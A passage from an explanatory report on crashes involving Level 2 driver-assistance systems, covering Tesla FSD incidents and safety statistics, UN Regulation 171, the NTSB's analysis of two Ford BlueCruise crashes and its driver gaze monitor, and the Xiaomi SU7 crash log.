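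By March 2026 NHTSA also had an open inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes, Electrek noted. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that in July the agency closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas. NHTSA cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" but stressed that it had not ruled out a defect. Federal investigators have also examined a crash in which a Tesla killed a woman in her home. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed.

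### A sleeping driver and two cars that stopped

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through flares and cones that closed four lanes of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car at motorway speed. Two officers standing behind the patrol car ran clear. Two more inside it were seriously injured but left hospital the next day. The 22-year-old driver told the California Highway Patrol that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

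That statement makes it sound more certain than it is that FSD was on. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* compared the local coverage. CBS Sacramento first reported that police had not established which system was in use, then reported two days later that investigators said the car was in FSD mode. NBC Bay Area reported that FSD's status was still unknown. The driver had a reason to blame the software after hitting a police car, and if he was asleep, he may not know what the car was doing.

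A police spokesman said the brakes seemed to have come on one or two seconds before the impact. The public accounts don't establish whether the driver woke up and braked, or whether FSD or automatic emergency braking did. If FSD was on, the car did not treat a row of cones and flares as a closed road, and the camera did not get the sleeping driver to wake up or the car to stop in time. The car's data should settle much of this.

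Stopping is not always safe either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, September 2026) describes two crashes, each of which killed the Tesla driver. The news site Electrek had matched both to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. They happened after dark in October 2025, and in each a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live motorway lane. In Seminole County, Florida, a lorry knocked the car into another lorry. In Mesa, Arizona, a pickup truck hit the car from behind.

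Tesla's reports recorded that a driver assistance system had been engaged. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* says more cautiously that a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, so it may or may not have still been on when the car stopped. Tesla had the account of each crash and the software version blacked out as confidential business information.

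Those details matter because the car may have stopped for several reasons. It may have braked for something that was not there, a component may have failed, or the driver may have stopped it. The car may also have slowed down and stopped because the driver did not respond to warnings, as Tesla designed it to do. In that case the monitoring worked, but stopping the car created the hazard.

### Does Level 2 prevent crashes?

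Tesla responds that drivers using its systems crash far less often than others. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 10.2 million kilometres driven with Autopilot on and one for every 1.6 million in Teslas without it. It gave the national average as one for every 1.1 million. At face value, driving with Autopilot is about nine times as safe as the national average.

Tesla's comparison of its crash rates with a national average has several problems. Tesla mostly learns of a crash through mobile data when an airbag or similar device has deployed, and its published rates generally count only those crashes. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. Counting only airbag crashes for one group of cars and all police-reported crashes for another would make the first group look more than five times as safe, even if the two were equally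 safe. How much this inflates Tesla's claim depends on which crashes its national average includes. Cars also can't send crash data if the crash breaks the antenna or there is no signal, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not known about.

People use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where all cars crash less often per kilometre. The transport researcher Noah Goodall tried to correct for this in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data* (2023). In Tesla's earlier figures, cars on Autopilot crashed 43 per cent less often than Teslas with only their active safety features on. After Goodall adjusted for the type of road, the difference shrank to 10 per cent. Even a fair comparison could not show that the car drives better than a person, because it would measure the car and its driver together, and the driver prevents some crashes by taking over.

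In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation, that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics".

In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, compared BMWs and Nissans that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The crash-avoidance features clearly reduced crashes, but there was no convincing evidence that partial automation reduced them further. The institute's president likened partial automation to a convenience such as heated seats.

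That comparison has a better baseline, but its data covered only which cars had the system, not whether it was on at the time of a crash. Owners drive much of their distance with it off, which would dilute any benefit or harm. The cars were also several years old by then, and none was a Tesla. So the finding does not rule out that a newer system prevents some crashes when used on motorways by someone who keeps watching the road. It does undermine the idea that Level 2 has a large benefit visible in ordinary crash records, and it suggests that Tesla's safety features deserve some of the credit that the company gives to Autopilot.

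Federal crash reports can't settle the matter. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but companies with connected cars learn of more crashes than those that rely on customer complaints. A carmaker can therefore look worse because it has better data. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two Ford crashes, called the national data "likely not comprehensive" and noted that no federal rule requires cars to record how their partial automation was working.

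Reports can also be late. Tesla filed its report on the fatal FSD crash of November 2023 in June 2024, and told NHTSA that limitations in how it labelled its data had kept it from searching consistently for similar crashes. In the inquiry into traffic offences, Tesla said in January that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) then gave it until late February to answer some questions.

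A fair test would compare crashes per mile with the system on and off, for crashes of the same severity, on the same kinds of road and with similar drivers. NHTSA took a step towards this in its July letter by asking Tesla for the monthly distance its cars had covered in each driving mode.

### The UN rules for supervised systems

American carmakers certify their own cars, so NHTSA tends to act after people have crashed. In Europe and many other places, an authority has to approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. Since September 2024, those authorities have had rules for Level 2 systems in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

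The regulation requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze, so checking steering-wheel torque alone is no longer enough. Above 10 kilometres an hour, this is the slowest sequence it allows for a driver who looks away and does not look back:

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
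| 13 seconds | Tell her to take control at once |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 150 metres in 5 seconds and 550 metres in 18. In 50 of the 109 frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than 5 seconds. A driver who looked down just as such a hazard appeared could hit it before a car that used the full allowance gave any warning, though manufacturers may warn sooner. The limits are better suited to catching a driver who has fallen asleep or is absorbed in a film than one who glances at a message at the wrong moment.

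Other provisions deal with failures that earlier crashes exposed. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the assistance system may not suppress it, as Uber's system did with Volvo's emergency braking. The car must tell the driver when it detects that it is approaching one of its limits, and the manufacturer must list the limits the car cannot detect and justify why they are safe. If the system can propose or start lane changes, it must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway, where possible and safe, before it stops because the driver is unresponsive. This would reduce the risk of stops like those that killed the drivers in Florida and Arizona, if unanswered warnings caused those stops. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what the system can do.

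The UNECE regulation warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. It also states that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", such as when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

The Netherlands approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 under Regulation 171, and Popa reported in September that an EU-wide vote was expected the following month. The regulation's original text left blank the specific rules for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, so that later amendments could add them. It would therefore be useful to know how the Dutch authority judged a system that plans its own turns and lane changes, and what evidence it had that drivers keep supervising it after months of use, but the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

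## The Ford BlueCruise crashes and the monitor that judged a distracted driver attentive

Before UN Regulation 171 required it, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, BlueCruise, used a camera to check where drivers were looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed, eight days apart, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. In both cars, the monitor classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact.

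The NTSB's report on both crashes is dated 31 March 2026. In the first crash, the car recorded each of the driver's glances, so we can work out how a monitor with stricter rules would have classified them.

### Two stationary vehicles at night

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and following directions to a charging station. BlueCruise was holding his car at 120 km/h in the centre lane when the car hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped there. The crash killed the Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. The NTSB could not determine why he had stopped.

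The road was straight and lit, with little traffic. The Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and at least some of its rear lights were probably on. The driver of a Chevrolet, who wasn't using cruise control, had come up behind the Honda a few seconds earlier and changed lanes in time. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The second crash happened at 3.16 a.m. on 3 March, in roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 116 km/h, where the limit was 72. The crash killed both men, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out.

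This hazard was harder to see. Given the shape of the road, the driver could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed, or almost 8 seconds at the speed limit. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have blocked her view for part of those 5 seconds, before it swerved around the stopped cars and hit the barriers.

### How a gaze monitor works

BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on mapped motorways that Ford has approved. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes, then assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central touchscreen or the footwell. Ford counts drivers as attentive only when their gaze is assigned to the windscreen.

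The estimate of gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, which is about 7 centimetres at the bottom of the windscreen.

The software also needs a rule for when looking away becomes distraction. Ford's rule times each continuous look away from the road. After 5 seconds, the car shows a message and sounds a chime, though the chime comes 3 seconds later if the driver is looking at the instruments. If she still doesn't look up, the car adds more insistent sounds and a vibration, and finally brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop. Any look at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

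Like the UN limits, this rule is better at catching long lapses than repeated short ones. It is poor at detecting a driver reading a map on a touchscreen, because such a driver typically looks down, glances up and looks down again.

### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The San Antonio driver was doing that. The table shows where he looked and the state of Ford's timer and another system, AttenD, at the end of each look. AttenD gives the driver a two-second "attention buffer", which empties while he looks away and refills while he looks at the road.

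| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Ford's timer | AttenD's buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Touchscreen, 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 0.9 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen, 1.6 s | 1.6 s | Empty |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 0.3 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen, 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Empty |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road, 0.2 s | 0 | 0.1 s |

The driver looked away for 4 of the 5 seconds, but no single glance away in the recording lasted longer than 1.6 seconds. The first may have begun before the recording did, but it can't have lasted 5 seconds, because that would have triggered an alert and the car gave none. He could have kept glancing away like this for the rest of the journey without getting an alert. The software recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

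The car sampled his gaze every 0.2 seconds, so these times are approximate. One passage of the NTSB's report puts his forward glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, but its itemised list, used here, adds up to 1 second. The lower figure would strengthen the case against Ford's rule.

A driver can learn very little from glances this short about whether a vehicle ahead is moving. On an empty road at night, the main clue is that the vehicle's image grows, doubling in size each time the distance halves. At constant speed, the Honda would have looked twice as large 6 seconds before impact as it did at 12 seconds, and twice as large again at 3 seconds. During the driver's first recorded glance at the road, its image grew by only about an eighth.

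He also had no reason to expect it. In laboratory studies that the NTSB cites, people could detect an obvious hazard in under half a second of video when half of the clips contained one, but they missed 57 per cent of the hazards when only 1 per cent of the clips did. People therefore take in far too little in 0.2 seconds to justify a rule that treats such a brief glance as a return to the road.

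### What stricter rules would have done

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, expects cars with top ratings to detect repeated short glances away from the road as well as long ones. As the NTSB describes the test, a car must respond when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver has looked at the road for 2 seconds.

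None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances would have restarted it. But he had looked away for only 4 seconds in the recording, so whether he reached 10 depends on what he did earlier. The only evidence of that is two alerts, which came 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each means he had been looking away continuously for at least 5 seconds and possibly 8.

The NTSB adds these to the final 4 seconds and estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is more than the alerts establish, because the look away that triggered the first one began at least 34 seconds before the crash and only about 1 second of it falls within the last 30. The known times he looked away add up to 10 to 13 seconds in that period, although he may also have looked away at other times without triggering an alert.

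The missing record between the alerts leaves three possibilities:

- If he never looked at the road for 2 seconds between the alerts, the count would have reached 10 by the second alert at the latest.
- If he did so between the alerts but not after the second, the known looks would have added up to between 9 and 12 seconds by the time of the crash. A warning might have come in the last few seconds or not at all.
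- If he looked up for 2 seconds after the second alert, the count would have restarted and reached only about 4.

The third possibility is quite plausible, because alerts are meant to make the driver look up, and 3 seconds passed between the second alert and the start of the recording. The cumulative rule suits his behaviour better than Ford's rule does, but we can't say that it would have warned him.

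Euro NCAP's limit for a single long look is 3 seconds instead of 5, so it would have triggered the second alert at least 10 seconds before the crash instead of 8.

AttenD treats looking away as a gradual loss of information about the road, which it tracks with a buffer measured in seconds. The buffer loses one second for each second the driver looks away and regains one for each second the driver looks at the road, according to *It's All in the Timing* (Seaman, Lee and colleagues, 2017). *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms* (Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher) explains that the buffer begins to refill 0.1 seconds after the driver looks back, to allow for the eyes and mind to readjust. The driver can look at the mirrors or speedometer for a second before the buffer starts to drain.

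Suppose the San Antonio driver's buffer was full when the recording began:

- The first look at the touchscreen reduces it from 2.0 to 0.6 seconds.
- The 0.4-second glance at the road adds 0.3, because of the delay, which brings it to 0.9.
- The next look at the touchscreen empties it after 0.9 seconds, which is 2.3 seconds before the crash.

A full buffer is the most favourable assumption. A buffer that started at 1.4 seconds or less would have emptied during the first look. AttenD would therefore have classified him as distracted at least 2.3 seconds before impact, at a time when Ford's software considered him attentive.

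| Rule | During the long look before the second alert | During the last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: 5 seconds continuously | Alert 8 seconds before impact | No alert |
| Euro NCAP: 3 seconds continuously | At least 10 seconds before | No alert |
| Euro NCAP: 10 seconds in 30 | Possible, if the count had not restarted | Possible, if the count had not restarted |
| AttenD: empty buffer | At least 11 seconds before | At least 2.3 seconds before |

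A warning 2.3 seconds before the crash would probably have come too late. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked up from the dashboard took about 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a sudden hazard. With that delay, the San Antonio driver would have had less than a second left to steer. AttenD's earlier warning would have been more useful, since the Honda came into view about 12 seconds before the crash.

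But the driver did get an alert 8 seconds before the crash, when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead. That was enough time to change lanes. Within 3 seconds he was looking at the touchscreen again, so even a perfectly timed alert might not have got him to watch the road for long enough to understand what was happening.

### Whether warnings change where drivers look

Kircher and colleagues report a small field test that supports that doubt. Seven people drove a Saab fitted with AttenD for about ten days while it silently recorded when it would have warned them. They then drove for three weeks with seat-vibration warnings turned on. On average, the drivers looked back at the road no sooner and no more after a real warning than after a moment when the silent system would have warned them.

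Seven drivers are too few to rule out a benefit, and the researchers compared the averages by eye. They suggest that a vibrating seat may be a poor way to direct someone's gaze. The drivers were also steering for themselves, so they had a stronger reason to look up than a BlueCruise driver has.

The test also shows a drawback of a strict rule. Each driver averaged 564 warnings over 4,350 kilometres, or about one every 8 kilometres. If most were for glances that seemed harmless, drivers would learn to ignore the warnings.

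Seaman and colleagues applied AttenD to recordings of ordinary driving, which included 22 drivers who were texting before a crash. Their buffers averaged 1.08 seconds, compared with 1.23 for drivers who texted without crashing and 1.98 for those who were only driving. The difference between the two texting groups could be due to chance. AttenD clearly detected texting but could not reliably identify which texting drivers would crash, because that also depends on what happens on the road.

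The buffer is better understood as a limit on situation awareness, though Seaman and colleagues interpret it as a sign of awareness. A driver had to look to see the Honda, but may have looked without understanding that it was stationary.

### A phone in front of the road

None of these rules would have helped in the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash. The monitor recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen throughout and classified her as attentive with high confidence. The camera's one saved image, from 2 seconds before the crash, shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and, at the top of the image, her left hand holding a dark rectangular object.

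Investigators tested whether she could have been looking at a phone. They put a driver of similar height in a stationary Mach-E, matched her position and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor classified his gaze as on the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked just below the windscreen with no phone in the way, it correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments.

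The camera sits below the top of the wheel and points at the driver's face, so it can't see most of a phone held there. The eyes point in nearly the same direction whether they are focused on the phone or on the road beyond it, so measuring gaze direction more precisely would not solve this problem. The software would need to detect the phone or recognise how the driver was holding her arms.

The test shows that the monitor would have missed a phone, but it does not establish whether she was using one. Phone records show no call or text at the time, and investigators never examined the phone, so they could not check for activity in other apps. The NTSB considers phone use likely because of the object in her hand and her failure to respond.

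Alcohol is another possible explanation, because an impaired driver might look straight at a stopped car and respond late or not at all. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody recorded when the sample was taken, so the cannabis result is weak evidence of how impaired she was when she crashed.

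Ford did not design the gaze monitor to detect impairment or drowsiness. The Mach-E has a separate system that infers drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it cannot work while BlueCruise is steering.

The NTSB also attributes her distraction partly to overreliance on BlueCruise, but on weaker evidence than in San Antonio. She had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash, and investigators inferred that she then held the phone where it would not trigger another alert. But they never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew the system. Hands-free mode had also been on for less than 90 seconds.

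Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported that the case was still pending, with no trial date, when the NTSB presented its findings.

### What the car would not brake for

BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to manage the car's speed. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it would not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Both drivers were relying on the system at higher speeds than that, so Ford did not expect their cars to stop.

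Radar measures an object's speed well, but it also picks up signs, bridges and other fixed objects, which can be hard to tell apart from a stopped car. The risk of confusion grows with distance, and a faster car has to react from farther away. Ford told the NTSB it worried about cars braking suddenly in fast traffic when nothing was in the way. Uber had the same worry when it delayed its test car's braking.

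Automatic emergency braking was supposed to provide further protection. The Mach-E's system brakes only when the combined radar and camera data identify a hazard with the highest of six confidence levels. Ford's representatives said they would not expect current systems of this type to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle when traveling at high speed in the dark.

The Philadelphia data show that the system did not detect the stationary Elantra until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away, and then with a confidence of zero. Two seconds before impact, the system had been tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, probably the Genesis leaving the lane, and it reported no vehicle in between. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. Even braking as hard as a car typically can on a dry road, the Ford would have needed more than 50 metres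 to stop.

The driver's attention, the cruise control and the emergency braking were not independent safeguards, because all three were prone to miss the same hazard. Drivers don't expect a stationary vehicle at night on a fast, empty road, and sensors struggle to confirm one.

### What the manual left out

The owner's manual told drivers they were responsible for watching the road and that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system. It did not mention that when the car was traveling above 65 mph, the cruise control would ignore some stationary vehicles. It said the emergency braking system could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, but warned that darkness and other conditions could reduce performance.

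Everyday driving could also mislead an owner. When traffic slows to a halt, the car has already detected the vehicle in front moving, so the 65 mph restriction does not apply. Below 65 mph, the cruise control may also brake for vehicles it has never detected moving. An owner who had often watched the car stop behind other cars could reasonably conclude that it stops for stationary cars.

The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. It reached this conclusion in the San Antonio case because the driver had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and had shown in conversation with Ford that he understood BlueCruise. These facts are good evidence that he knew he was supposed to supervise, but not that he knew about the speed threshold, which he could not have learned from the manual. In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB could not determine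 how much experience the driver had with the system.

Neither driver told investigators what they expected the car to do, so we don't know whether the missing warning affected them. A warning in the manual might have changed little anyway, since drivers in the Volvo experiments hit an object after being told that the car could not handle it. But drivers can have specific false beliefs about the car that training to "stay alert" doesn't correct. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, 12 to 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 systems as fully self-driving.

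The car could more usefully tell the driver, as it passes 65 mph, that it may not slow for stopped vehicles. Designers would have to keep this from becoming another message that drivers soon ignore. They could also limit hands-free driving to speeds the sensors can handle.

### Speed and the limits of emergency braking

The Philadelphia Ford's speed left both the driver and the sensors less time to react. The car could adjust its cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require the driver to use this feature. Even with it on, a driver could set a speed up to 20 mph (32 km/h) over the limit.

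The NTSB infers that the feature was off, because the car was travelling 27 mph over the limit. That inference depends on the camera having read the roadworks signs, since the car's map still had the old 55 mph limit and 72 mph is within 20 mph of that. In either case, the system let her drive 27 mph over the roadworks limit.

Safety ratings gave buyers little information about braking at such speeds. When Ford built these cars, the US government's rating programme and IIHS tested emergency braking for a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tested it at up to 80 km/h (about 50 mph). The Mach-E did well in all three programmes.

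A new US standard would cover both crashes. From September 2029, most new cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, emergency braking must activate, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car before impact.

Braking could save lives even when it doesn't prevent a collision. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had braked hard from 146 feet (45 metres) away, it would have hit the Honda at 39 mph instead of about 74. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision falls from about 76 per cent at 74 mph to less than 1 per cent at 39. However, the car has to detect the obstacle that early, and the Philadelphia car did not.

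### Causes and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the San Antonio driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and relied too much on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position in the lane. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It found that speeding and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise contributed.

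The gaze monitor appears in neither statement of causes, although it is a main subject of the recommendations. The omission is defensible, because nobody can show that a better alert would have prevented either crash. The recommendations address the broader risk that other drivers can behave the same way for hours without a warning from the car.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require that driver monitors in Level 2 cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, and repeat alerts soon enough to limit the time spent looking away. It asked Ford to make the same changes, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to set suitable limits on speeding. Drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, though neither driver in these crashes had. The requests to Ford cover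 new vehicles, so they would not necessarily improve cars already on the road.

The board also asked for better records. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Investigators needed Ford's help and special tools to confirm that BlueCruise was on. The San Antonio car's main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash, and the one in Philadelphia saved data from only the last 2 seconds before impact, too little to establish when the Genesis changed lanes.

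In a response carried by KTVZ, Ford stressed that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and said it would give the recommendations serious consideration. This defence is accurate but doesn't address the main criticism, which concerns Ford's design choices. Ford designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds and deliberately set the cruise control's speed threshold.

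NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance. NHTSA's defects office had also opened an investigation, according to WardsAuto.

### European and insurance-industry tests

The European Union has required distraction warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. These systems must monitor the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP's tests go further, but carmakers need to pass them only for a high rating, not to sell a car.

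Besides setting limits on long and repeated glances, Euro NCAP tests whether a car can detect phone use, including a phone held near the upper left or upper right of the steering wheel. The NTSB describes these positions as 9 to 11 o'clock and 1 to 3 o'clock. The object in Philadelphia seems to have been between them, at the top of the wheel, so a car might pass this test and still fail to detect an object there.

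In the United States, IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024. It checks how accurately they track the driver's eyes and head, whether they notice a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the wheel can fool them. According to the NTSB, IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with rival systems. Its driver monitor still had the weaknesses that these crashes exposed.

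Euro NCAP now also tests how cruise control alone responds to a stationary vehicle, at speeds up to 130 km/h. Such a test could have shown buyers the Mach-E's 65 mph threshold before anyone crashed.

### Why looking at the road is not proof of attention

A long look away from the road is strong evidence that a driver is distracted, because nobody can see a hazard while reading a touchscreen. Looking at the road is much weaker evidence that a driver is paying attention, since the drivers on Volvo's test track who hit an object they were looking at would have passed every gaze rule discussed here.

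Staring at the road can even be a sign of distraction. Kircher and colleagues cite studies in which people doing a demanding listening task concentrated their gaze more on the centre of the road. One algorithm therefore treats drivers as mentally distracted if more than 92 per cent of their gaze is on the road centre, and as visually distracted if less than 58 per cent is. NHTSA describes a version of this approach in its account of detection methods. But a careful driver on an empty, straight road may also look mostly ahead, so a high percentage doesn't prove mental distraction.

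Safe-D's *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness Through Driver Monitoring*, a project at Virginia Tech, concluded that where a driver looks isn't enough to tell whether she is attentive, and that a monitor should at least take the car's speed into account. A related study, *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status*, tested four buffer-based methods on video of 24 drivers. The best one combined glance location with speed. Speed matters because a car travels 67 metres during a two-second look at a screen at 120 km/h, but only 17 metres at 30 km/h.

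*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* describes a successor to AttenD with several added buffers that depend on the traffic situation. A driver approaching a junction, for example, might need to check the side roads as well as the road ahead. This could make alerts more relevant, but it relies on the car having accurate information about the road. In San Antonio, the car would have had to detect that a Honda had stopped in its lane.

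## The Xiaomi crash and a handoff seconds before impact

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi car hit a concrete barrier near Tongling in eastern China, killing all three occupants, who were university students. Unlike in the Ford crashes, both the car and the driver responded to the obstacle before the impact, about a second apart.

The car was a Xiaomi SU7, the first car from a company better known for phones. It was running Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that controls speed, changes lanes and takes motorway exits under the driver's supervision. Roadworks had closed part of the motorway, and traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway.

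### What Xiaomi's log records

Xiaomi published part of the car's log within days. The table follows the version in Gizmochina, a technology news site.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assistance switched on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | Car warns of an obstacle and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control: steering 22 degrees left, brake at 31 per cent |
| 22:44:26 | Steering 1 degree right, brake at 38 per cent |
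| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier; last reported speed 97 km/h |

The car had also warned the driver earlier about slight distraction and having her hands off the wheel. The news site TechNode places these warnings within the eight minutes before the crash. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, a translation of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, instead describes eight minutes of smooth driving between them and the obstacle warning. In either case, the earlier warnings don't show where she was looking at 22:44:24.

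All the times, speeds and steering angles here come from Xiaomi. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reports that the company gave the data to the police on 31 March and that Tongling set up an investigation team. The team does not seem to have published a finding by December 2026. Ge's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* (2025) blamed the driver for misusing the system but cited no official source. Caixin's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door Handle Safety* (2026) reports that police found the driver fully responsible for a different SU7 crash, in Chengdu.

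### Two seconds or four

The car hit the barrier between 2 and 4 seconds after the warning, according to the log's timestamps. These are in whole seconds, so the true interval could be up to a second shorter or longer. KrASIA gives two seconds in one passage and implies about four in another. The difference matters because a car travelling at 116 km/h covers 32 metres every second.

If the SU7 slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, it was 59 metres from the barrier 2 seconds before impact and 118 metres away 4 seconds before, the two possible times of the warning. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, which would stop a car travelling at 116 km/h in about 65 metres and 4 seconds.

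| | Impact 2 s after the warning | Impact 4 s after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the barrier at the warning | 59 m | 118 m |
| Average braking, as a share of hard braking | 33% | 16% |
| If the car had braked hard at the warning | Hits at 34 km/h | Stops 53 m short |
| If the driver had braked hard 1 s later | Hits at 89 km/h | Stops 21 m short |
| If she had braked hard 2.1 s later | Hits before braking | Hits at 54 km/h |

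The last two rows assume that the car held its speed until she braked, which is slightly pessimistic, since it had begun to slow.

In the 2-second case, a perfect emergency stop from the moment the driver took over would have reduced the impact speed by only about 8 km/h. In the 4-second case, the same stop would have saved everyone in the car. The published log doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so nobody can say how much her light braking contributed. Police may be able to tell if the data Xiaomi gave them has finer timestamps.

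Hard braking by the car would have helped in both cases. At 34 km/h, a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 97 km/h. KrASIA reports that the SU7 had earned the top rating in an insurance-industry crash test at 64 km/h, and that the dummies were unharmed. The Tongling car hit the barrier with more than twice the energy of that test and caught fire.

### A quick response to a late warning

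The driver's first input came about a second after the warning. In the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with a 5-second time budget took 2.1 seconds on average to respond. A driver that slow would have hit the barrier at Tongling in both cases, even if she then braked at full force.

She may have reacted so quickly because she was already watching the road. She may also have seen the barrier before the warning and been waiting for the car to deal with it, as some of the drivers on Volvo's test track apparently did. The log doesn't show which of these is true, because it records what she did with the wheel and pedal but not what she had seen.

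Her next actions were less effective. Engineers told 36Kr that hard braking usually takes about 60 per cent of brake pressure, roughly twice what she applied at first, and that turning the wheel 22 degrees at that speed could cause a skid. But she seems to have steered the correct way. Photographs show that the barrier struck the front of the car on the passenger's side, which is the right side in China, so she had nearly got past it on the left.

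One might expect a sharp turn with light braking from a driver who has noticed an obstacle but not yet worked out where the road goes. It was night, and she had about a second to understand that traffic was crossing to the other carriageway. The entry "driver took control" therefore means that she was steering and braking, but not that she had the situation awareness she needed to drive.

Taking over may also have reduced the car's total braking. In most cars, pressing the brake pedal cancels cruise control, so her 31 per cent may have replaced the car's own braking instead of adding to it. Xiaomi's published entries don't include how hard the car was braking before she intervened. A car that has already detected an obstacle could keep braking at least as hard as before when the driver touches the pedal.

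### Why the car warned so late

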